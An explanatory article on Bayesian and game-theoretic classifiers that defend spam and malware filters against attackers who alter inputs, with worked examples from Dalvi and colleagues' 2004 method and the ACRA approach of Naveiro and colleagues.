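# Bayesian classifiers that infer the original input when an attacker may have altered it

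## What goes wrong when inputs are altered before a classifier sees them?

A classifier is a program that assigns an item to one of a fixed set of classes based on measured properties, called features. Email providers use classifiers to detect spam, antivirus firms use them to detect malicious program files, and banks use them to detect fraudulent payments. Security classifiers usually have two classes, malicious and innocent. Once a classifier is in use, the people behind the malicious items change their messages or files until it labels them innocent. The study of classifiers under this kind of attack takes its name from *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington.

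One family of defences that grew out of that paper is Bayesian, meaning it expresses uncertainty as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. When an item arrives, the defender (whoever runs the classifier) considers what it may have looked like before any tampering, weights each possibility by how likely the attacker was to make the necessary change, and bases the decision on the weighted total. It helps to look first at how an ordinary classifier reaches a decision, because the attack exploits one step in that process.

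### Probabilities first, then a decision

Most classifiers work in two steps. First, the program learns from labelled examples how probable each class is given an item's features. Here x stands for the features, and P(malicious | x) is the probability that an item with those features is malicious. For an email, x can simply be a row of zeros and ones, one for each word on a chosen list, with a 1 where the word occurs in the message. Most spam experiments in this literature use a list of 54 words.

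In the second step the classifier turns the probability into a label, and here the costs of error matter as well. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is to the defender. With two classes there are four outcomes: spam caught, spam missed, a legitimate email delivered, a legitimate email flagged. The expected utility of a label is the average of its two possible utilities, weighted by the class probabilities:

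expected utility of label c = u(c, malicious) · P(malicious | x) + u(c, innocent) · P(innocent | x)

Here u(c, malicious) is the utility of giving label c to a malicious item. The classifier picks the label with the higher total. If every correct answer is worth 1 and every error 0, this reduces to picking the more probable class.

The two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Losing a job offer in the spam folder is worse than deleting one more advertisement by hand. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) therefore also tests utilities of 1 for a correct label, −1 for missed spam, and −2, −5 or −10 for a flagged legitimate email. Suppose a message is 80% likely to be spam. With the −2 penalty, flagging it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, and delivering it has 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, so the filter flags it. With the −10 penalty, flagging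 drops to −1.2 while delivering stays at −0.6, so the filter delivers it.

Dalvi and colleagues put the rule as a threshold on the odds. The classifier flags an item when

P(malicious | x) / P(innocent | x) > [u(innocent, innocent) − u(malicious, innocent)] / [u(malicious, malicious) − u(innocent, malicious)]

With the three penalties above, the right-hand side is 1.5, 3 and 5.5, which correspond to spam probabilities of 60%, 75% and about 85%. A defender who penalizes false alarms more heavily needs stronger evidence of spam, so an attacker has less evidence to hide.

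### Where the probabilities come from

Bayes' rule gives one route to P(malicious | x). It runs the question backwards, from how often malicious items have such features to how probable it is that an item with such features is malicious:

P(malicious | x) = P(malicious) · P(x | malicious) / P(x)

P(malicious) is the overall share of items that are malicious. Spambase, a public collection used in much of this work, holds 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam, so the estimate there is about 39%. P(x | malicious) is the probability that a malicious item has exactly the features x. The denominator is the same for both classes, so it doesn't affect which one is more probable.

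P(x | malicious) is hard to estimate directly. A list of 54 words allows 2⁵⁴ different emails, around 18 quadrillion, and a few thousand examples include almost none of them. Naive Bayes, which was widely used in early spam filtering, assumes that within each class the words occur independently of one another. The probability of the whole email is then the product of the probabilities of its entries, which the program can estimate by counting. The method is called naive because this assumption is false, since words like "credit" and "card" often appear together. Naive Bayes is also quick, and Dalvi and colleagues chose it partly because it performed so well in practice.

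Naive Bayes calculates the odds that a message is spam by multiplying the overall odds of spam by one factor for each word on the list. The factor is the probability of the word's presence (or absence) in spam, divided by the same probability in legitimate mail. Each word's presence or absence therefore raises or lowers the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the rest of the message contains. This makes the method easy to compute but also easy to manipulate.

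Naive Bayes is a generative model, meaning that it describes how features arise in each class, through P(x | malicious) and P(x | innocent), and computes the class probabilities with Bayes' rule. A discriminative model learns P(malicious | x) directly, without modelling how the features arise. Examples include logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and standard neural-network classifiers. In *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020) describe another group, including support vector machines, that maps features straight to labels. For these, the defender first has to convert the output into probabilities through a separate calibration step.

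On clean data, the choice between a generative and a discriminative model is largely a matter of accuracy and convenience. The choice matters more when a defender wants to infer what an altered message originally said. A generative model can give the probability that a spammer would have written a message other than the one the filter received. With a discriminative model, the defender must get that probability some other way.

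### An attack at operation time

Now suppose an attacker changes an item before it reaches the classifier. The item's features before the attack are the original instance, x. The attack, a, turns x into the observed instance, x' = a(x), and the classifier receives only x'.

To get past filters, spammers misspell words typical of spam, replace them with synonyms or break them up with stray punctuation. They also add words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, a trick known as good-word insertion. Malware writers similarly obfuscate their programs, rewriting the code so that it looks different to a detector but still does its job. Naveiro Flores (2020) gives this as a second standard example in *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático*, a doctoral thesis on secure machine learning.

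Adding one word to a spam email may be enough to get it past a filter. Suppose the word "meeting" occurs in 5% of spam and 40% of legitimate emails. Its absence multiplies the odds of spam by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, and its presence multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. A spammer who adds the word therefore cuts the odds by a factor of almost 13 without changing the advertisement. If the odds were 9 to 1, a 90% probability of spam, they fall to about 0.7 to 1, or 42%, and a filter that treats both kinds of error as equally bad delivers the message.

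The spammer needs an even smaller change to beat the filter with the −10 penalty. That filter's threshold is 5.5 to 1, so any change that divides the odds of 9 to 1 by at least 1.64 is enough.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in naive Bayes, but other classifiers have the same weakness. When Rios Insua and his co-authors let an attacker change at most two words in each spam message, the accuracy of a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) fell from 94.6% to 66.3%, and the accuracy of three other standard classifiers also fell sharply.

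These defences assume that the training data are clean, so the defender's estimates of P(x | malicious) and P(x | innocent) describe unaltered items soundly. They also assume that the attacker interferes only once the classifier is in operation. In poisoning, by contrast, the attacker corrupts the training examples so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. Attacks during operation are usually called evasion attacks, though Naveiro and colleagues call them exploratory.

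The attacker also changes only malicious items. People who send ordinary email have no reason to disguise it, and the spammer has no access to it. The attack therefore does not change the false positive rate (the share of innocent items flagged) of an attack-unaware classifier, which treats the observed features as unaltered. It harms only the false negative rate (the share of malicious items missed). The assumption is reasonable for spam and malware, but it excludes attackers who want innocent items flagged, such as a saboteur trying to get a rival's newsletters sent to the junk folder.

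Finally, the attack is deterministic, so a given change to a given item always has the same result. The defender's uncertainty is about which change the attacker made, if any.

The attack-unaware classifier errs by computing the probability that an item is malicious given that its *original* features were x', when the defender knows only that the *observed* features are x'. An email that contains "meeting" may come from a colleague, from a spammer who happened to use the word, or from a spammer who added it to fool the filter. The training data cover only the first two cases, because nobody had a reason to disguise anything when the defender collected the data.

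The obvious remedy is to retrain on recent mail, and Dalvi and colleagues report that in their day people repeatedly rebuilt the classifier by hand. Some learning methods adapt to data that drifts over time, but they treat the drift as independent of the classifier. A spammer changes his messages because of the filter and will change them again when the filter changes, so it seems worth modelling the spammer.

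An attacker is limited in how he can alter an input. If he could make a malicious item identical to an innocent one, no classifier could catch it. But a spammer's message must still sell something, and each change takes some effort. The attacker's aims and the effort involved make some alterations much more likely than others, so a defender who roughly understands them has evidence that the features alone do not contain.

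### What does each side know about the other?

The traditional tool for such a conflict is game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's utilities and probabilities, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end. A spammer would know the filter's estimates and how much the defender loses from each error. The defender would know how much the spammer gains from a delivered message and loses by changing each word. She could then calculate exactly what he will do with any message.

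Dalvi and colleagues make this assumption but acknowledge that it is unlikely to hold in practice. They argue that each player can probably make a rough guess at the other's parameters, and they leave imprecise knowledge to future work. Naveiro and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic in security, where the parties actively conceal what they want and what they know. This criticism seems fair. A defender could plausibly make a rough guess, but a defender who treats that guess as exact will rule out attacks that a slightly different spammer would choose.

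Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) advises one side of a conflict by modelling the opponent's decision with uncertain utilities and beliefs. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The analyst writes down probability distributions for what the opponent wants, what he can do, what he believes and how he reasons. She then solves his decision problem using these distributions, which gives a probability for each action he might take, and chooses the action that maximises her own expected utility given those probabilities. For a spam filter, the defender estimates how likely a spammer is to turn one message into another. If she assumed common knowledge, she would have to treat each such change as certain or impossible.

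Naveiro and colleagues trace the idea behind adversarial risk analysis to work by Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey and by Howard Raiffa, both from 1982, on a Bayesian approach to games. In this approach, a player assigns probabilities to the opponent's moves much as she would to any other uncertain event, but it leaves open where those probabilities should come from. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out adversarial risk analysis in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2009, deriving the probabilities from a model of the opponent's own decision. Because the method does not assume common knowledge, its advice depends on the analyst's beliefs about a person she has probably never met. Bayesian methods will not protect her from bad advice if those beliefs are confidently wrong.

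### From 2004 to 2024

Dalvi and colleagues presented their classifier at KDD, a data-mining conference, in Seattle in August 2004. It computes the easiest disguise that would work for the attacker, then the best response to that disguise. Both steps assume common knowledge. Most later research also used game theory.

The version built on adversarial risk analysis came much later. Naveiro presented it in November 2017, and his paper with Redondo, Ríos Insua and Ruggeri appeared in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* in 2019. The method, ACRA (adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis), handles two classes and requires a generative model.

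In April 2020 the same four, now with Víctor Gallego, posted a preprint, *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*. Its method, AB-ACRA, samples possible original inputs using approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates data and keeps the draws whose output is close to what the classifier observed. This made the approach usable with discriminative models. The journal version, *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, by Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, appeared in *Statistical Science* in August 2024. For large problems, it uses a different procedure that runs during training.

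## How does a game-theoretic classifier respond, and what must it know?

Dalvi and colleagues model spam filtering as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender has the four utilities set out above, and she may also pay to measure each feature. Reading the words of an email costs almost nothing, but in counter-terrorism a single measurement can require staff and expensive equipment. The attacker gets more utility from a malicious item that gets through than from one the classifier catches, and none from innocent items, however they are classified. Changing x into x' costs him W(x, x'), the sum of the costs of the separate changes.

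The attacker will disguise a message only if the changes take away less utility than he gains by having it delivered instead of caught. In the paper's spam tests, a delivered message is worth 20 to him, a caught one is worth 0, and each added word subtracts 1. He will therefore add up to about 20 words, and if that isn't enough to get the message through, he sends it unchanged.

### Why the paper does not solve for an equilibrium

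The usual solution of a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Each of the defender's strategies in this game is a whole classifier, and there are so many possible classifiers that an equilibrium is hard to find. Three yes/no features allow 8 different messages and 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling them. With n features there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ classifiers, and the best general algorithms known in 2004 could take time exponential in that number. Dalvi and his co-authors state that an equilibrium always exists in one special case, where each change either costs the attacker one unit or is impossible. Even then, computing it requires the exact probability of every possible message.

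They also objected that equilibrium strategies assume the opponent plays optimally, which they considered highly unrealistic here, and that standard game theory gives no guidance when he doesn't. So they worked out a short sequence of moves instead. The defender trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter on clean mail. The attacker, who believes the filter doesn't account for him, finds his best attack on it. The defender then finds the best classifier against that attack. Rios Insua and colleagues call this a "forward myopic" version of the game.

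In the last move, the defender assumes that the attacker has played his best against the original filter, which brings back part of what the paper had just rejected. The sequence does make the method faster.

### The cheapest disguise

Naive Bayes makes the attacker's problem manageable because each feature adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. Let gap(x) be the amount by which a message's log odds of being spam exceed the log of the filter's threshold. The filter flags the message if the gap is positive. The attacker then solves this problem:

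minimise W(x, x') subject to log odds(x) − log odds(x') ≥ gap(x)

The earlier message has odds of 9 to 1, so for a filter that treats both errors as equally bad, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.20. Adding "meeting" lowers the log odds by 2.54, so that one word is enough. Two weaker words that each lower the log odds by 1.2 would also work, but the attacker would have to add twice as many words. The paper calls the message with "meeting" added the minimum cost camouflage because it gets past the filter with the fewest added words.

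When all words cost the same, the spammer can add the most helpful ones first until the message crosses the threshold. When costs differ, the task is at least as hard as the knapsack problem (choosing items of different weights and values under a limit), for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The paper's algorithm gets around this by rounding the log odds to whole steps, then building a table of the lowest-cost way to achieve each drop in the log odds using only the first feature, then the first two, and so on. The attacker can make the answer as precise as desired by using smaller steps.

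### Working back from the disguise

The defender can run the same calculation for any message, so she can tell which originals would have ended up as the observed instance x'. These are the candidate originals. The attack changes only one of the quantities in her use of Bayes' rule, the probability of the observed features among malicious items. Its new value is

P_A(x' | malicious) = Σ P(x | malicious), summed over every x that the attacker would turn into x'

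The sum includes x' if the attacker would have left it unchanged, either because naive Bayes already classifies it as benign or because no disguise is worth making. The defender uses this sum in place of P(x' | malicious) in the ordinary expected-utility rule.

Suppose the email with "meeting" arrives, and adding that word was the spammer's easiest disguise. If no other email could have been altered to produce it, the original was either this email or the same email without "meeting". The word occurs in 5% of spam, so the version without it is 19 times as common among spam as the version with it. The classifier adds the probabilities of the two versions, which gives 20 times the figure that naive Bayes uses and raises the odds of spam from 0.71 to about 14. In effect, all spam of this kind now contains "meeting", compared with 40% of comparable legitimate mail, so the word is now evidence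 of spam.

By the same reasoning, if an email of this kind arrives *without* "meeting", the formula gives it zero probability of being spam, because it treats the spammer as certain to have added the word. This helps legitimate senders whose mail naive Bayes used to flag. But it also lets through unaltered spam from a spammer who is too lazy to disguise his message, or who values a delivered message at less than the cost of adding one word.

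Checking every possible message to find the candidate originals is impractical, so the method assumes that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it through an intermediate value. Then, if x' is the lowest-cost disguise for some original, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for any version of that original with only some of the changes made. The defender can therefore start by undoing one change at a time, and need only combine the single changes that lead back to a candidate original. In the experiments, summing over only the originals one change away worked well, although this gives a lower bound on the true total.

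### The spam experiments

The tests use two email collections, with ten-fold cross-validation (ten rounds, each holding out a different tenth of the data for testing). Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs, and 789 spam messages. The defender scores 1 for each correct label, −1 for each missed spam message, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for each legitimate message flagged as spam.

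The attacker changes his messages in a different way in each of three tests. In the first, he adds words at a cost of 1 each. In the second, he adds words at a cost of 0.1 per character, which allows 200 characters. In the third, he replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each. The table shows how many of Ling-Spam's 481 spam messages each filter missed. The three figures in each cell are for false-alarm penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000, in that order.

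| Attack | Naive Bayes | Classifier of Dalvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 / 124 / 165 | – |
| Added words | 481 / 481 / 481 | 93 / 123 / 164 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 / 477 / 477 | 94 / 124 / 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 / 413 / 414 | 164 / 196 / 229 |

Adding words defeats naive Bayes completely, and the game-theoretic classifier recovers almost all of the loss. It still misses about as many spam messages as naive Bayes missed before any attack, which makes sense because the spammer had no reason to disguise messages that already got through. Replacing words with synonyms harms naive Bayes less, but the game-theoretic classifier recovers a smaller share of that loss.

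The paper's charts report average utility, which makes the failure look milder than it is. With the penalty of 10, the counts for added words give an average of about 0.66 for naive Bayes and 0.94 for the new classifier. A filter that catches no spam can still score 0.66 because five in six of the messages are legitimate. On Email-Data, where more than half the messages are spam, the average for naive Bayes under attack falls below zero.

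False positives on Ling-Spam fell from one or two to none, except for one in a synonym test. The authors attribute this to the effect described above, where undisguised mail becomes less suspicious. The explanation is sound, but one or two messages out of 2,412 are too few to show much. They also trained on Ling-Spam and classified Email-Data, ignoring the difference in their shares of spam, and the results were only marginally worse.

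A further experiment on Ling-Spam repeated the game for many rounds. In each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model by adding words. The adversary-aware classifier beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never stabilized, and the defender's utility alternated between two values. Words typical of legitimate mail appeared in so much of one round's spam that the next model no longer treated them as signs of legitimate mail. The attacker then stopped adding them, and they became useful again a round later.

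In the main tests, the attacker has exactly the costs, budget and strategy that the defender assumes. The tests therefore measure how well the method works when its assumptions hold, but provide little evidence of how well it would work against a slightly different spammer.

### What the defender has to know

The calculation requires the defender to know the attacker's gains and costs, and the attacker to know the defender's filter. The defender also assumes that the attacker thinks the filter does not account for attacks and that he always picks the lowest-cost disguise.

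A small error about the attacker's costs can make the defender miss an attack. Naveiro and colleagues point out that if she treats those costs as known exactly, the probability that he turns a given malicious original into the observed instance is always 1 or 0. Suppose she believes that "meeting" is the word that costs the spammer least to add, but "agenda" costs him less. When he adds "agenda", she gives the true original an attack probability of 0, so it drops out of her sum and she may classify the message as legitimate, as naive Bayes did.

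The 2004 paper acknowledges most of these limitations. It says that the players are unlikely to know each other's parameters, and it lists as future work attackers who do not know the exact form of the classifier, attackers who act suboptimally and several attackers at once. The authors also expected that such classifiers would always need regular human intervention.

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how he could learn enough about it to attack. Their algorithms do this efficiently for linear classifiers, as they demonstrated on real spam data. Naive Bayes is linear in the log odds, so a patient spammer could find out much of what he needs, which makes the assumption they criticised partly realistic. Their work doesn't help the defender learn what the spammer wants, which he still has to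 do.

### Letting the attacker foresee the response

In the 2004 sequence, the spammer attacks the old filter without considering that the defender will respond. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, criticise this simplification and use a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. The attacker moves first by choosing a transformation of all his malicious items, and the defender observes the result and retrains her classifier. He anticipates this, so at equilibrium he chooses the transformation that brings him the most profit after her best response.

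Their example is malware that sends spam from infected computers. A detector raises an alarm when a machine sends too many emails. The attacker can avoid detection by sending almost none, but then he earns nothing, and the defender can't lower the threshold too far without flagging ordinary users. The two may settle at a volume that neither wants to change. If the defender finds the resulting error rate too high, she needs new features rather than a better threshold.

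In a simulation with a single feature, the classifier's error rate before any attack is 0.22%. When the attacker's penalty for altering the feature is small, even the classifier's best response lets a significant share of malicious items through. As the penalty rises, the attacker alters the items less and the error rate falls back towards 0.22%. A defender can use such results to decide which features are worth acquiring, because a feature that works well today may be useless once attackers have adapted.

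The model still assumes that each player knows the other's utility function. The authors argue that much of the relevant information is public and that the defender can estimate the utilities in some applications. She can also rerun the model with different penalties. That seems reasonable for planning, where a range of answers is useful, but it helps less when a filter must classify a single message immediately. The model also requires the defender to have seen the attacker's transformation before she responds.

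### Games with an unknown attacker

In other models, the players move at the same time. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, looked for conditions under which such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because, if there are several equilibria, the two sides may choose strategies from different ones, and the combination can be bad for either side.

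*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) drops the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's goal. The defender instead has a prior probability distribution over the parameters of that goal. The paper gives conditions under which the resulting Bayesian game has a unique equilibrium, and compares the equilibrium strategy in experiments with a Nash strategy, a worst-case strategy and ordinary linear regression. It deals with regression, which predicts a number, so it does not directly provide a spam filter.

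Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, apply the idea to classification. Their attacker belongs to one of a fixed number of types, each with its own gains and losses, and the defender knows only how probable each type is. She may use any classifier and may choose among classifiers at random. Suppose a message is worth U to an attacker if it gets through and costs him D if she catches it. To keep his expected gain at or below a level G, she must detect the message with probability at least

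(U − G) / (U + D)

With U = 20, D = 5 and G = 10, the required probability is 40%. If there are several types, she uses the highest probability required for any of them, or zero if none is positive. The defence then depends on one number, G, for each type instead of a separate decision for every possible message, which makes it practical to compute.

This attacker composes his message from scratch, so the defender has no original to infer. In the basic model, both players know the list of types, the utilities of each type, the prior over the types and the distribution of innocent items. Only the attacker's actual type is hidden from the defender, and, as in any standard Bayesian game, the attacker knows exactly how uncertain she is about it. Roussillon and Loiseau later relax part of this by letting the defender train on labelled data without knowing the prior or the distribution of innocent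 items, though she must still know the range of possible gains for each type.

### The case for not guessing

Game theorists have a serious reply to the complaint about common knowledge. A worst-case (minimax) strategy does not require the defender to predict how a particular spammer will behave. Such a prediction may be wrong, and a spammer who discovers it can exploit it. The minimax strategy maximises the payoff the defender is guaranteed whatever the attacker does. In the game of Roussillon and Loiseau, the defender's equilibrium strategy has this property, which they give as a reason to consider it robust.

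The argument is weaker for equilibria in general. When the players' interests are not directly opposed, an equilibrium strategy may not be a worst-case strategy, and Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues note that in simultaneous games the result can be bad for both players if only one plays the equilibrium strategy. The defender also needs the attacker's utilities, or at least a prior over them, to compute an equilibrium. Likewise, the floor in Roussillon and Loiseau's game holds only for the payoffs and type probabilities the defender assumed.

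Even a defender who plans only for the worst case must specify which changes the attacker can make, because no classifier can stop an attacker who can make any change. The possible changes depend on the file format or the text of the message, so they are often easier to determine than the attacker's goals, which she doesn't need to guess.

Preparing for the worst case can make a classifier too pessimistic. In their study of online lending, Kantarcıoğlu and his co-authors consider the worst case unlikely, because applicants face heavy penalties for altering their details. A lender who checks claims of home ownership knows that applicants have little to gain by lying about it. If she prepares for the worst case anyway, she ignores that knowledge and may turn away honest borrowers to stop a fraud that few applicants would attempt.

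## How can a classifier reason back to the original input?

ACRA, the classifier by Naveiro and colleagues, keeps the central step of Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 classifier, which adds up the probabilities of all the originals that could have produced an observed message. Dalvi and colleagues treat the attacker's behavior as certain, so they count an original in full if the attacker would turn it into the observed message and leave it out otherwise. ACRA weights each malicious original by the attack probability, which is the defender's probability that the attacker turns it into the observed message.

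A spam filter that checks for only two words is enough to show the whole calculation. Suppose 40% of mail is spam. The word "prize" appears in 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, and "seminar" appears in 10% of spam and 50% of legitimate mail. Within each class the two words occur independently, as naive Bayes assumes. The spammer can add "seminar" to a message but can change nothing else.

A message with both words arrives. Such messages make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of unaltered spam and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 of legitimate mail. Multiplying by each class's share of all mail gives 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032 for spam and 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.060 for legitimate mail. Naive Bayes, which treats the message as unaltered, therefore calculates the probability of spam as 0.032/0.092, or 34.8%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it delivers the message.

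### Listing the candidate originals

The defender first works out which changes the attacker could make to any item, including no change. The candidate originals are the items that one of these changes would turn into the observed instance. In the example, the two candidates are a message that already had both words and a message with only "prize". A message with only "seminar" is not a candidate, because the spammer can't add "prize".

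The set of candidate originals is just as easy to write down for a longer word list if the attacker adds at most one word. It consists of the observed message and every version of it with one listed word removed, so a message with 12 of the 54 listed words has 13 candidate originals. If the attacker may add up to two words, the 66 versions with two listed words removed bring the total to 79.

For a defender who may not know exactly which changes are possible, Víctor Gallego's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), suggests treating every instance within a chosen distance of the observed one as a possible original. This set will usually include some instances that no attack could turn into the observed one, but they do little harm because a sensible model of the attacker gives them an attack probability of 0. Choosing too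 short a distance is worse, because the set may then exclude the true original, and later steps cannot recover it.

### Deriving the rule

The thesis writes X for the original features and X' for the observed ones. An attack-unaware classifier uses P(malicious | X = x'), but the defender needs P(malicious | X' = x'). By Bayes' rule,

P(malicious | X' = x') = P(malicious) · P(X' = x' | malicious) / P(X' = x')

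She can again ignore the denominator. The clean training data give her P(malicious) but not P(X' = x' | malicious), which depends on the attacker. She can get it by splitting the event into steps: a malicious item starts out as x, the attacker chooses a change a, and the result is x'. Adding up all the ways this can happen gives

P(X' = x' | malicious) = Σₓ Σₐ P(x' | x, a) · P(a | x, malicious) · P(x | malicious)

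Attacks are deterministic, so P(x' | x, a) is 1 if the change a turns x into x' and 0 otherwise. All the terms in which the attack leads somewhere else disappear. If P(x → x') stands for the attack probability, what remains is

P(X' = x' | malicious) = Σ P(x → x') · P(x | malicious), summed over the candidate originals

Innocent items arrive unaltered, so the defender can estimate P(x' | innocent) directly from the training data. Naveiro and colleagues note that the rule could be extended to attackers who also alter innocent items. The defender would then replace P(x' | innocent) with a sum of the same form, using a second set of attack probabilities for those items.

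Putting the two classes together, ACRA picks the label c that maximises

u(c, malicious) · P(malicious) · Σ P(x → x') · P(x | malicious) + u(c, innocent) · P(innocent) · P(x' | innocent)

Only the attack probabilities are new here. The utilities are the defender's own, and a generative model trained on clean data provides the rest.

The attack probabilities in the sum need not add up to 1, because each describes what the attacker does with a different original. For any one original, the probabilities of everything he might do add up to 1. In the example, a spammer whose message contains only "prize" might add "seminar" with probability 0.7 and leave the message alone with probability 0.3. If his message already has both words, he leaves it alone with probability 1. The sum for a message with both words therefore uses the weights 0.7 and 1.

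### The message with both words

The defender gets the figure of 0.7 from a model of the spammer's own decision, in which his gains and beliefs are uncertain. Messages with only "prize" make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of spam before any attack, so the sum is

1 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.584

This is over seven times the 0.08 that naive Bayes uses. Multiplying it by the 40% share of spam gives 0.2336, while the figure for legitimate mail stays at 0.060. The probability of spam therefore rises from 34.8% to 79.6%, so the filter now flags the message.

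If both kinds of error are equally bad, the verdict changes once the sum passes 0.15, which takes an attack probability of only about 0.097, far below 0.7. Messages with only "prize" are nine times as common in spam as messages with both words, so even a small chance that the spammer alters them adds a lot to the sum. A defender who has only a rough idea of how often the spammer alters messages can therefore still be confident in the decision.

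The attack also changes how she should treat messages without "seminar". The table gives the figures for all four possible messages, assuming that the spammer never alters a message without "prize", since naive Bayes already delivers those.

| Words in the message received | Share of spam before the attack | Share of spam after the attack | Share of legitimate mail | Spam probability, naive Bayes | Spam probability, ACRA |
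|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" and "seminar" | 0.08 | 0.584 | 0.10 | 34.8% | 79.6% |
| "prize" only | 0.72 | 0.216 | 0.10 | 82.8% | 59.0% |
| "seminar" only | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| neither | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 23.1% | 23.1% |

Both spam columns add up to 1, because the attack only moves spam from one row to another. A message with only "prize" becomes less suspicious, because most spammers who wrote one would have added "seminar" before sending it.

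In naive Bayes, "seminar" always multiplies the odds of spam by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In ACRA, its effect depends on the other word. Among messages without "prize", the factor is still 0.2. Among messages with "prize", 73% of spam now contains "seminar", compared with 50% of legitimate mail, so the factor is 1.46 and a spammer who adds "seminar" slightly raises the odds of spam instead of lowering them.

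An attack probability of 0.7 can describe two situations. There may be many spammers, of whom seven in ten add the word, or there may be one spammer who always does the same thing, and the defender is 70% sure that he adds it. The calculation is the same for a single message but differs over thousands, because the lone spammer adds the word to either all of his "prize" messages or none, and the defender could gradually learn which from the mail. ACRA doesn't learn in this way. Naveiro and colleagues mention repeated play, in which the defender would update her beliefs about the attacker's utilities and probabilities, as a possible extension.

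### Adding the costs of error

The rule can also be put as a threshold test. Flagging has the higher expected utility exactly when

Σ P(x → x') · P(x | malicious) > t

where

t = [u(innocent, innocent) − u(malicious, innocent)] · P(x' | innocent) · P(innocent) / ([u(malicious, malicious) − u(innocent, malicious)] · P(malicious))

As before, the first entry in each utility is the label and the second is the true class. To derive the inequality, we require the expected utility of flagging to exceed that of delivering, then collect the malicious terms on the left. The final division keeps the direction of the inequality as long as catching spam is better for the defender than missing it.

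Everything that depends on the attacker's behaviour is now on the left, while t contains only the defender's costs and what she knows about legitimate mail. Two users can therefore share one model of the spammer and still reach different verdicts on the same message. Suppose both score 1 for a correct label and −1 for missed spam, but one scores −5 for a false alarm and the other −10. For the message with both words, the first user's threshold is

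t = (1 + 5) × 0.10 × 0.6 / ((1 + 1) × 0.4) = 0.45

The second user's threshold is 0.825. The sum is 0.584 for both users, so the first user's filter flags the message and the second user's delivers it.

| Utilities | Threshold t | Attack probability above which the filter flags the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| False alarm scores −2 | 0.225 | 0.201 |
| False alarm scores −5 | 0.45 | 0.514 |
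| False alarm scores −10 | 0.825 | none |

The last row shows a limit of modelling the attacker. Even if the spammer adds "seminar" every time, the sum reaches only 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.80, still below 0.825. The probability of spam is then 84.2%, below the roughly 84.6% this user requires. Her filter would not flag the message whatever she assumed about the attacker, because too many legitimate senders use both words. She could catch it only by adding features that better separate spam from legitimate mail, or by accepting more false alarms.

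### Common knowledge as a special case

Under common knowledge, every attack probability is 1 or 0, so the weighted sum becomes a plain sum over the originals that the spammer is certain to turn into x'. This is the formula of Dalvi and colleagues. Naveiro and colleagues derive Dalvi's classifier from the weighted-sum classifier in this way, as does *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*.

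In the two-word example, naive Bayes gives a message with only "prize" a spam probability of 82.8% and catches it. Adding "seminar" lowers the probability to 34.8%, so the message gets through. The spammer always adds the word if delivery is worth more to him than the effort, and never does otherwise. Under common knowledge, the spam probability of a message with both words is therefore either 84.2% or 34.8%, while ACRA can give any value in between.

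The difference is larger for a message with only "prize". A defender who is certain that the spammer always adds "seminar" gives the message zero probability of being spam and delivers it, as in the earlier example with "meeting". With an attack probability of 0.7, ACRA computes a 59.0% probability of spam and flags the message if both kinds of error are equally bad.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 400 of them spam, and seven in ten spammers add the word. If both kinds of error are equally bad, naive Bayes misses about 314 spam messages and flags 60 legitimate ones, a total of 374 errors. A common-knowledge filter, built on the assumption that every spammer adds the word, misses about 166 and flags 60, a total of 226. ACRA misses 80 and flags 120, a total of 200. ACRA necessarily makes the fewest errors here because the example gives it the spammers' true behavior. But it flags twice as many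 legitimate messages as either of the other filters, so a user who hates false alarms would not choose this setting. If the rule used her own utilities, the threshold would rise and the filter would flag fewer messages.

### Why average over the originals?

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* gives each possible original input a probability and averages the expected utility over all of them, because the defender rarely knows which attack took place. The preprint points out that the simpler approach of classifying only the most likely original would be right if she knew the attack and could undo it.

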